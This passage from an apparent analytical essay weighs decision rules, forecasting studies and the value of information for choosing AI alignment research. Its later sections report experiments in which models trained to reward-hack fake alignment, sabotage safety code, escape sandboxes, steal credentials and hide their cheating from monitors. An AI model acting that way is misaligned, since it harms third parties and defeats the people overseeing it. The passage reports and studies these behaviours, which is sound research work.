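The robust project has the highest expected value only if p is between about 0.4 and 1 per cent. Below that range the present-harm specialist is better, and above it the takeover specialist is. A person who follows maximin here has declined to give a probability, but makes the same choice as someone who is sure that the takeover argument has less than a 1 in 250 chance of being sound.

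The tournament's estimates were for extinction, not for the soundness of an argument, but they show that a small difference in p can change the choice. With p at the forecasting specialists' median of 0.38 per cent, the present-harm specialist narrowly wins. With p at the AI experts' 3 per cent, the takeover specialist wins easily. People who could agree only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.6 could still agree on the choice, because the takeover specialist is best throughout that range.

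Both rules have another weakness, even with the original scores. Maximin depends on what the scores measure. Suppose they measure how well the world goes overall, and the world starts 100 units worse off if the takeover argument is sound. The results in that column become −90 for the takeover specialist, −99 for the present-harm specialist and −94 for the robust project. Each project's worst result is now in that column, so maximin favours the takeover specialist, even though each project makes the same difference as before.

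Minimax regret avoids this problem, since a change that affects all the projects in a column equally doesn't change the gaps between them. But its ranking of two projects can depend on which other projects are on the list. Suppose the list also included a project against AI-assisted fraud that would score 0 if the takeover argument is sound and 14 if it isn't. The largest regrets would become 14 for the takeover specialist, 9 for the present-harm specialist, 10 for the robust project and 10 for the fraud project. Under minimax regret, the researcher should then switch from the robust project to the present-harm specialist because of a project they aren't going to choose.

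Giving up probabilities therefore does not by itself favour robust research. The rules can all agree on the robust project when scores are of similar size in both worlds. But when the stakes are very unequal, the choice of rule matters as much as the choice of probability would have, and it is no easier to settle.

### Searching for the futures where a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. It has roots in an argument there about the Falklands War. In April 1982, a British task force set out on a two-month voyage to the South Atlantic, and everyone knew which forces would meet there. Analysts who distrusted RAND's combat simulations challenged their colleagues to predict the outcome. The colleagues declined, saying the models were for insight rather than prediction. Lempert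 thinks the sceptics should have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to send and how to use them.

*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006) describes the method as a loop. Analysts propose a strategy and run it through a computer model under a very large number of assumptions about the future. They look for clusters of futures in which it does badly, work out the tradeoffs of hedging against those, then revise the strategy and test it again. They want a strategy that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

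The mathematician who is thinking of building a detector for cheating AI systems could do a small version by hand. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 possible futures:

- Is the takeover argument sound?
- Will very capable systems arrive by 2028?
- Will such systems learn to fool the detector?
- Would companies build an equally good detector anyway?

A plan to spend three years on the detector fails if companies would have built one anyway. It also fails if the takeover argument is sound and very capable systems either arrive by 2028 or learn to fool the detector. In total, the plan fails in 11 of the 16 cases.

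Companies do the same work in eight of the 11 futures where the plan fails, so the mathematician could concentrate on kinds of cheating that customers never notice and companies have little reason to look for. The plan would then fail in six futures. Releasing a rough version after a year would deal with the early deadline and reduce that to four, though the tool would be less polished. In all four, the takeover argument is sound and the systems fool the detector. The mathematician could hedge by spending part of the time on methods that don't depend on how a system behaves during tests, or by deciding in advance what evidence that systems recognise tests would justify changing projects.

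Four failures out of 16 do not mean a 25 per cent chance of failure, because the count gives every future equal weight and a different list of questions would have produced a different count. But the exercise does let people who disagree about the whole takeover argument discuss something narrower. They can discuss how likely capable systems are to fool this particular detector, and how much they would give up to be protected if that happens.

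Analysts have used the method for water supplies and climate policy, where they can model fairly well how actions lead to results. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that people have so far made only limited use of established risk management and safety engineering on the most advanced AI. Some recent work at RAND shares the aim of robust decision making. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its options open, instead of trying to win a race or slow one down. Rich Girven describes a version of the stress test that uses people instead of a computer model. Over a year, policymakers, researchers and industry leaders played through AI crises in 52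 two-hour exercises, using nine scenarios. This RAND work addresses national strategy and crisis planning, and doesn't compare research projects.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to comparing research projects this way, because nobody has an accepted model of how a year of alignment research changes what happens. Lempert answers that an exploratory model doesn't have to predict anything, since its purpose is to show what follows from different assumptions. But the search can only find failures in futures that somebody thought to include. Ziosi and colleagues have a similar worry about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Such arguments can't rule out unknown risks, and relying on them may create a false sense of safety.

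### "No regret" policies

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a less formal approach in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They ask policymakers to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They describe three groups of "no regret" policies that should help whatever happens with AI. The first group protects society in general, by supporting a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and skill, for example by funding research on AI risks, requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent, and bringing more technical experts into government. The third consists of direct defences, such as early warning systems, duties to report harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

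This is a looser use of "regret" than Savage's. In his sense, a policy has no regret only if nothing else on the list would have been better in any world. The robust project in the original table helps in both worlds, but its regrets are still 4 and 2. Early warning systems would also probably do some good in every world, but the money might have done much more elsewhere. A "no regret" policy in the looser sense is one that does no harm, and it may not be the best use of a limited budget.

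Narayanan and Kapoor say that many policies can't meet even this standard. Compromise between the camps doesn't work well for these policies, because each side's remedy undermines the other's. They think that releasing powerful models openly, promoting competition and having several regulators instead of one would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave many users exposed to the same faults.

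Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously go ahead with the measures that promote resilience, and be ready to change course. A commenter on their 2024 essay had already noticed that this approach is one-sided. They wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, open release does not help if the risk is high.

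They have since defended the choice in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that openly available models trail the most advanced ones by months, so restrictions can gain only a little time, and governments would need ever more intrusive powers to enforce them. Defences further downstream would help whether or not AI is the source of a threat. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders more carefully. The argument is strong for misuse, because an attacker needs materials and a target, and defenders can protect both. It is weaker for a takeover, since a system that could defeat human resistance in general could presumably get past these defences too.

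The camps conflict less over research, since funding two research programmes doesn't usually make either of them useless. Narayanan and Kapoor say compromise is healthy in research funding, and they suggest joint projects between researchers with opposing views. But they also count some technical safety work as nonproliferation, including methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and they believe that most nonproliferation measures make society less resilient in the long run. On their view, work on these methods would help one camp at the other's expense. The help may also be small for now, since determined users can often restore the suppressed abilities, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

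In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the position as a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think many AI executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, take only the power seriously, while people who want to protect existing institutions from change take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, which puts them in the "missing quadrant" of the title. They still prefer resilience, but they now also plan to test the opposing view. They are founding a research organisation that will, among other things, measure how close AI is to automating AI research, since many forecasts of explosive progress assume that it will.

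### Small probabilities of vast harm

High stakes can also make expected value look absurd. In the table with the multiplied scores, a 1 per cent chance that the takeover argument is sound is enough to favour the takeover specialist. If the scores in that column were another thousand times larger, a chance of 1 in 100,000 would be enough. Some people consider the loss of all future generations so bad that almost any probability would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

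A finite version, known as Pascal's mugging, comes from Yudkowsky, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet anyway, and promises to use magic to repay him with an enormous number of happy days. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however low he sets the probability, the mugger can promise enough days to make the expected value favour handing over the wallet.

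The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends this uncomfortable conclusion, which he calls fanaticism, in a 2022 paper, "In Defense of Fanaticism". Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than a modest good for certain. Wilkinson compares a certain benefit, such as saving one life, with a far larger benefit that is slightly less certain. The riskier option seems better. The same trade can then be repeated, with a slightly lower probability and a far larger benefit each time. If each step reduces the probability by 1 per cent of its current value, it falls below one in a billion after 2,062 steps. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better than the starting point, the last option must be better than the first.

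Somebody who rejects the conclusion has to say that at some step a very slight fall in probability outweighs any gain, even though the step before it was fine. Or they have to deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Wilkinson thinks both are harder to accept than fanaticism.

In 2019, Bradley Monton argued that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, because someone who always maximises expected value will give up everything they have for prizes they will almost certainly never receive. Monton accepts a cut-off, which Wilkinson finds implausible, and lets people differ about where it should be. One problem with his view is that what people ignore depends on how finely they divide the outcomes. A 1 per cent chance of disaster can be divided into a million different ways for it to happen, each with a chance of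 one in a hundred million, and a person who ignored each of them would ignore the whole danger.

This dispute matters less for AI than people often assume, because most of the stated estimates aren't small. The forecasting specialists' median of 0.38 per cent is about 1 in 260, and people buy insurance against less likely events. Monton's own cut-off is far below one in a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that the estimates are much too high, but that is an objection to the evidence for the estimates, and it doesn't show that anyone who acts on a 3 per cent risk is making the same mistake as the mugger's victim.

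The probability that one person will make the difference is much smaller. In the earlier example, an extra researcher-year had about a 1 in 138,000 chance of deciding whether researchers solve alignment in time. For someone who thinks the takeover argument has a 0.2 chance of being sound, that falls to 1 in 690,000. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, and by his standard no individual should bother with alignment research. But in the same example, the whole field had a 43 per cent chance of success from 20,000 researcher-years. If everybody treated their own contribution as zero, nobody would do the work and the field would lose that chance. People who want to ignore small probabilities should therefore apply the cut-off to the group's chance of success, at least when many people are making the same choice.

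### When even the sign is unknown

Every score in the tables was zero or more, so the only doubt was how much good a project would do. But sometimes people can't tell whether an action will do good or harm overall, which philosophers call cluelessness.

In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind of cluelessness from a serious one. Helping somebody across a road slightly delays the traffic, which changes when people get home and perhaps which children they conceive. Over centuries, the effects could include the birth of a saint or a tyrant. But we have no more reason to expect a tyrant if we help than if we don't, so these possibilities cancel out and helping is still sensible. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

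Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. Saving lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good for people later on and that it would be bad. The arguments don't cancel out just because nobody knows which is stronger.

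Alignment research can raise the same difficulty. A better way of making models follow instructions might prevent accidents, but it might also make AI more profitable and bring dangerous systems closer. Suppose a project does 10 units of good if the safety benefit outweighs the acceleration, and 8 units of harm if the acceleration outweighs the safety benefit. Someone who can say only that the chance of the good result is between 0.3 and 0.6 gets an expected value between −2.6 and 2.8, and calculating more carefully with the same information won't show whether it is positive or negative.

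The rules that don't use probabilities don't help here either. If the robust project in the original table might score −3 instead of 6 when the takeover argument is sound, its worst result is −3 and its largest regret is 13. Maximin would then favour the present-harm specialist, and minimax regret would favour the takeover specialist. But the specialists may also have hidden harms, and if all three projects could do serious damage, the rules' results would only reflect which harms someone had thought to include in the table.

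One rule is that a choice is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. This would let the researcher choose almost anything, including doing nothing. It is more useful to compare how each project would cause harm. A detector that outsiders use to expose cheating also gives companies something to sell, but its commercial value is probably smaller than that of a method that makes every model more obedient. The researcher may still not know whether either project would do more good than harm, but has a reason to worry less about the detector.

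## When is research worth doing for what it would tell us?

Researchers who can't agree on the odds may be able to learn more before they choose. Some alignment research is worth doing mainly because it helps people find out which problems they have, even though it makes no system safer by itself. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, meaning how much better we can expect a decision to turn out because we learned something before making it. A result has no value of this kind if it couldn't change any later choice.

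### What a test is worth

The researcher is choosing among three projects, and the stakes are of similar size whether or not the takeover argument is sound. The specialist takeover project scores 10 if the argument is sound and 0 if it isn't, the specialist present-harm project scores 1 and 6, and the robust project scores 6 and 4. If the researcher gives the argument a 30 per cent chance of being sound, the expected scores are 3, 4.5 and 4.6, so the robust project is narrowly the best choice.

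Now suppose the researcher could find out for certain before choosing. They would pick the takeover specialist if the argument is sound and the present-harm specialist if it isn't, for an expected score of

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2

Perfect information is therefore worth 2.6. The robust project doesn't enter that calculation, because anyone who knew which world they were in would specialise. Information and robust research are partly substitutes, since researchers have less need for projects that work either way when they can learn more in time to act on it.

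Real tests make mistakes. Imagine one that gives a warning in 80 per cent of the worlds where the argument is sound and in 20 per cent of the others. In 100 such worlds, 30 are sound and the test warns in 24 of them. It also warns in 14 of the 70 unsound ones. After a warning, the chance that the argument is sound is 24 in 38, or 63 per cent, and the takeover specialist is the best choice. After silence it is 6 in 62, or 10 per cent, and the present-harm specialist is best. The expected score is

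0.24 × 10 + 0.14 × 0 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.56 × 6 = 5.82

The test adds 1.22 to the 4.6 that the researcher could expect without it.

Running the test takes time away from the projects, so for this researcher it is worth running only if it takes less than about 21 per cent of the available time. But other people can use the result too. If somebody gave up a whole year's project, worth 4.6, to run the test, the benefit to others would exceed that loss once four colleagues in the same position acted on the result, since each would gain 1.22, or 4.88 in total. Funders and laboratories therefore have more reason to pay for such tests than any one researcher has to run them.

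The same test can be worthless when far more is at stake in one world than in the other. If the scores in the sound column are a hundred times larger, the takeover specialist is the best choice at 30 per cent and still the best at 10 per cent, so neither result would change the decision. With the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to warn in more than 98 per cent of worlds where the argument is sound for the absence of a warning to change the decision. People who think a takeover is both fairly likely and enormously bad have little use for more evidence about whether the argument holds. They would gain more from evidence about which kinds of research could prevent a takeover.

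### When the worst worlds look like the best

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that the most pessimistic scenarios, in which safety is essentially unsolvable, might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The signs of a bad scenario could be sudden and hard to spot. Anthropic therefore made it a top priority to find out which scenario is real, and argued that people should act as if a bad scenario were still possible until they have enough evidence against it.

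In the worked example, the test may therefore give a warning in far fewer of the worlds where the argument is sound than people hope. Suppose it gives a warning in only 30 per cent of those worlds and in 20 per cent of the others. A warning then raises the chance that the argument is sound to just 39 per cent, and the researcher stays with the robust project. If there is no warning, the chance falls to 27 per cent, where the present-harm specialist is very slightly better. The test now adds only 0.07.

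| Warns if argument sound | Warns if argument unsound | Chance of soundness after a warning | Chance of soundness after silence | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.60 |
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% | 1.22 |
| 30% | 20% | 39% | 27% | 0.07 |
| 30% | 1% | 93% | 23% | 0.67 |

A researcher who mistakes the 30 per cent test for the 80 per cent one would switch projects whenever it gave a warning and feel reassured whenever it didn't. Their expected score would be 4.47, lower than the 4.6 they could have had by ignoring the test.

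The last row of the table is more encouraging. That test also misses 70 per cent of the bad worlds, but it hardly ever gives a false alarm, and it keeps more than half the value of the 80 per cent test. An alarm may therefore be strong evidence even if bad worlds can look good and the absence of one tells us little. Researchers who take Anthropic's warning seriously should look for behaviour that has few innocent explanations. A model that threatens somebody in an artificial role-play may only be following the script, but it would be much harder to find an innocent explanation for one that repeatedly disabled its own monitoring during ordinary work.

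### Which answers would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has tried to find out what evidence would change the minds of people who disagree about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range predictions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

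The worried participants and the sceptics read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They mainly debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Some of this small change had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

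The participants and organisers also proposed about 250 cruxes, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and should change somebody's estimate for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Finding one would alarm the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If no such model were found, the worried group would be reassured, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

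Two things help explain this. If one near-term question could settle the dispute, people who already disagreed about its answer could see that it was the source of their disagreement, and people who agreed about its answer would have little left to argue over. The two groups also disagreed more about timing than about direction. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But they gave similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. A question that closes in 2030 can't settle much of a dispute about whether something will happen this century or four centuries from now.

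The study's definition of catastrophe excludes a takeover that leaves most people alive, and one worried participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think that outcome more likely. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about what would change people's minds on the takeover argument. It is also small, and the organisers chose participants because they strongly disagreed, so undecided people might respond more to the same evidence.

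To find better questions, the institute ran a second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

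McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer would change a forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction, on average. They expressed the score as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn from being told whether extinction happens. They compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

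Even the best scores were low. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3 per cent. The second scored 3.6 per cent and was about whether AI systems would take away basic rights from part of a country's population by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of it for more than a year. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28 per cent. The superforecasters mostly wanted to see concrete harm, while the experts learned more from questions about whether alignment had worked.

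A research project can't answer the superforecasters' favourite question. Society would learn the answer only by suffering the harm, which is a reason to look for experiments that could give some of the same information earlier and with less damage.

Both studies measure how far an answer moves a belief, which isn't the same as how much it improves a decision. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two imaginary questions, each with a 20 per cent chance of the answer yes. The first would move a worried person from 25 per cent to 6.2 per cent on a yes, and to 29.7 per cent on a no. The second would move a sceptic from 1 per cent to 3.37 per cent on a yes, and to 0.41 per cent on a no. Suppose that these were chances that the takeover argument is sound, and that the stakes were a hundred times higher if it is. The worried person would work on takeover whatever the answer, so the answer has no value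 to them. The sceptic would narrowly favour the takeover specialist at first and switch to the robust project after a no, so a question that moves their belief by less than three percentage points would raise their expected score by about 19 per cent.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions in *Roots of Disagreement* close in 2030, and those in *Conditional Trees* start to close that year. But the Forecasting Research Institute can already check part of its 2022 tournament, in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI several times higher than superforecasters did. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that answers were known for 38 of the 172 questions by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, of reaching gold-medal level at the International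 Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants had been so far and how much danger they saw in the long run, so there is little reason here to treat the people who worry most as the best guides. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons.

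Good forecasters were especially poor at predicting AI, so their lack of interest in the takeover argument is only modest evidence against it. This weakens a reply made in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One commenter had suggested that the worried group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different. Another thought this was probably right, but answered that if a long and complicated argument fails to move a group of clever people with good records, it is probably nowhere near good enough.

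The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a large panel of experts and superforecasters. In 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose by 0.20 points in the nine months between surveys, and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About three-quarters of the people who answered both times stayed within a point of their first answer.

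AI advanced faster than their opinions changed. The same survey asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours. The record was about 1.5 hours when the survey began, and METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

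The panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert put it at 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The 2023 participants had not found progress in most AI capabilities very informative, so this fivefold difference suggests that the speed of progress may be a better crux than it seemed in 2023. The comparison is rough because the panel considered a less extreme disaster and two very different rates of progress.

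Waiting for a disaster to settle whether the takeover argument holds could take a long time. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts thought such an event, if it happens, was as likely as not to come by 2035, which puts the chance by that date at roughly 31 per cent. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Both remain dangers even if the takeover argument is unsound, so such an event might frighten everybody without showing whether the argument holds.

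Forecasting of this kind may soon cost much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several language models continually estimate the chance of catastrophe. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans at ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how one event would change the chance of another, as an ability that still needs testing. Both of the institute's studies depended on conditional forecasts by humans, and until the questions close, it can't check whether those people change their minds as they expected.

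### Acting on some risks and deferring others

A laboratory can't wait until 2030 to decide what to work on. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind deals with what the paper calls the evidence dilemma. For most risks from a new technology, the paper recommends releasing the technology in stages, watching for harm and fixing what goes wrong. That doesn't work for harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because people have to prepare before it happens. But early preparation rests on thin evidence and may turn out to be unnecessary, disproportionate or impossible to carry out.

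DeepMind sorts the risks and works now on those that could come from capabilities it can already foresee. These include people misusing AI and AI systems knowingly acting against their developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research the systems are asked to do. DeepMind also works on systems whose goals turn out to differ from the intended ones in new situations.

DeepMind defers risks from capabilities when it can't yet see how those capabilities would arise. One such risk is goal drift, where a system reasons so powerfully while in use that it revises its basic concepts, and its goals change with them. DeepMind also defers risks from superintelligence and from systems that rewrite their own parameters. Its paper leaves out gradual disempowerment because that problem probably calls for new norms and institutions rather than a technical fix.

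Deferring work on a risk lets researchers learn more before they start. Later evidence may show that the worry was unfounded, and defences are easier to design when people know what they are defending against. Suppose a year of work will be three times as effective once researchers understand how the dangerous capability arises. Deferring is then better if they have more than a one in three chance of still having a year to do the work. If half of the deferred worries will also prove unfounded, and researchers can move the effort they save to the other half, the chance only needs to be more than one in six.

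The chance of getting that year depends on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity: AI's general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. People should then be able to see new dangers coming. But if AI systems take over much of AI research, several gradual steps could fit into a few months, so Shah and colleagues add the condition that safety research speeds up too. They expect AI to help both kinds of research about equally for the foreseeable future, but don't know whether that will last.

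Somebody also has to notice when a deferred risk becomes real. DeepMind deferred goal drift because, in April 2025, AI systems' ability to learn new things while in use looked much too weak to cause it, and asked people to keep checking. Capable people who tried hard to predict AI progress expected it to come later than it did, which suggests that these checks should be frequent.

Anthropic's warning is a more serious difficulty. Capabilities can grow smoothly while the evidence about goals changes all at once, because a system that had been hiding its goals would show no jump in ability when it stopped hiding them. To its credit, DeepMind doesn't defer the problem of deception. But it relies on continuity partly because researchers can test their methods at each stage and discover any false assumptions, which works only if the tests would reveal those assumptions.

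DeepMind expects AI systems to do most of the work on superintelligence, with each generation helping to align the next. Shah and colleagues point out that this requires systems that share the goal. A contained but unwilling system might do poor alignment research that nobody could check, so preventing severe harm isn't enough. Deferring the problem to these systems therefore makes it more valuable to know whether they are aligned.

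### Experiments that separate the worlds

An experiment helps distinguish two hypotheses only if they predict different results. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Another record on a capability test may be good evidence about when that will happen, but it does little to settle what the groups disagree about.

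The premise about goals is more promising. It implies that rewarding a model for high scores can give it motives that extend beyond the task. If a model is instead made of many separate reflexes, as Grace pictures it, rewarding it for cheating at programming would probably mostly teach it to cheat at programming.

In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also started to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned and cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave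 well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent.

The part of the result described above supports the takeover argument's premise, while the rest supports the view that the problem is tractable. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour did not develop. The researchers had also supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment shows what realistic training can do to a model given that knowledge, but not how often ordinary training has the same effect.

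Someone might judge that such spreading misconduct was 60 per cent likely if the takeover argument is sound and 40 per cent likely if it isn't. The result should then raise their confidence in the argument from 30 to 39 per cent, and with the original scores they would keep the robust project. If the cheating had stayed narrow, their confidence would have dropped to 22 per cent and they would have switched to the present-harm specialist. The experiment was worth 0.24 to this person before they knew the outcome, even though the actual result didn't change their choice.

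Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become more scattered the longer they reason. This is evidence in the opposite direction, but the two results are compatible. A model can acquire a general tendency to misbehave without being consistent enough to carry out a long plan. In that case, the premise about goals would be better supported than the premise about unified agents.

Such experiments would be more informative if people on both sides wrote down their forecasts first. Otherwise, each side can easily say afterwards that it had expected the result.

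Researchers often judge a model's motives partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", that this reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of what the most advanced models are doing. A test that uses this reasoning may move from the second row of the table towards the third while its users still trust a result that shows no problem.

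One way to guard against this is to measure how often a test misses. Shah and colleagues recommend alignment stress tests, in which a separate team tries to show that some assumption in a safety plan is false. The team can also build a "model organism", a model deliberately given a particular fault. If a test detects the fault in 24 out of 30 such models, and raises a false alarm for 14 out of 70 models without it, its users can replace the invented 80 and 20 per cent with measured figures. These figures hold for faults like those the team knew how to plant. A goal that arose by itself in a more capable system might be much better hidden, and the measured 80 per cent would then be too high.

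## Which research directions do good in both cases?

A test that reliably caught planted faults would be worth having whether or not the takeover argument holds. It is harder to be sure that a whole line of research would be useful in both cases without looking at results. Researchers published many results in 2026, after AI agents had cheated on evaluations, broken into real organisations' computers and organised themselves in ways nobody intended. These results are strong evidence that work on reward hacking, model internals, evaluations and incidents, and groups of agents is useful if the argument fails, but much weaker evidence that it is useful if the argument holds.

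### Reward hacking

People who use AI systems to write code already suffer from reward hacking when the code passes its tests but doesn't work. Reward hacking may also lead to much worse behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 of the company's own training environments in which they knew a model could cheat. The resulting model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat, as expected. In simulated security exercises it also broke out of its confined environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one exercise it attacked a target that it had described as real. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

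A developer that tolerates cheating in training therefore risks getting a model that will do serious damage to finish a task. That risk is a good reason to work on the problem even if every premise about takeover is false. However, the exercises were simulations, and Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that reward hacking contributed to the real break-ins of 2026.

The Hacker-Opus experiment gives the takeover argument less support than one might expect. The argument depends on AIs having goals that outlast a task, but the researchers found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or win rewards beyond its task. It behaved well wherever it had no obvious grader to satisfy. In the 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, however, a model that had learned to cheat did try to sabotage a safety project. The misconduct therefore spread further in one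 experiment than in the other, although overlapping teams at the same company ran both.

A model that wants only to pass the current task may still be hard to distinguish from one with longer plans, because both try to please whoever is grading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure how far a model's conduct depends on what it thinks will score well. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and the developer prefers the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

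grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does)

If the first copy uses the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points, and the model mostly follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. The late version's honesty also depended far more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty than the early version's did.

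Punishing bad behaviour may not remove it. A model that behaves well only because it scores well looks the same to a grader as one that behaves well for better reasons, and punishment may only teach the first kind of model what graders look for. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor rated as innocent. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to.

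The value of work on reward hacking therefore depends on the method. Repairing tasks and graders so that cheating is no longer rewarded should help whether or not the takeover argument holds, since it stops training from teaching models to cheat. Penalising whatever a detector catches may improve today's products, but if the argument is sound, it could leave developers with models that still cheat and hide it better. Repair is also harder, and Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become more difficult to eliminate as models improve.

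### Looking inside models

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model rather than what it writes or does. It should be most useful when a model's good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe, as people who accept the takeover argument fear.

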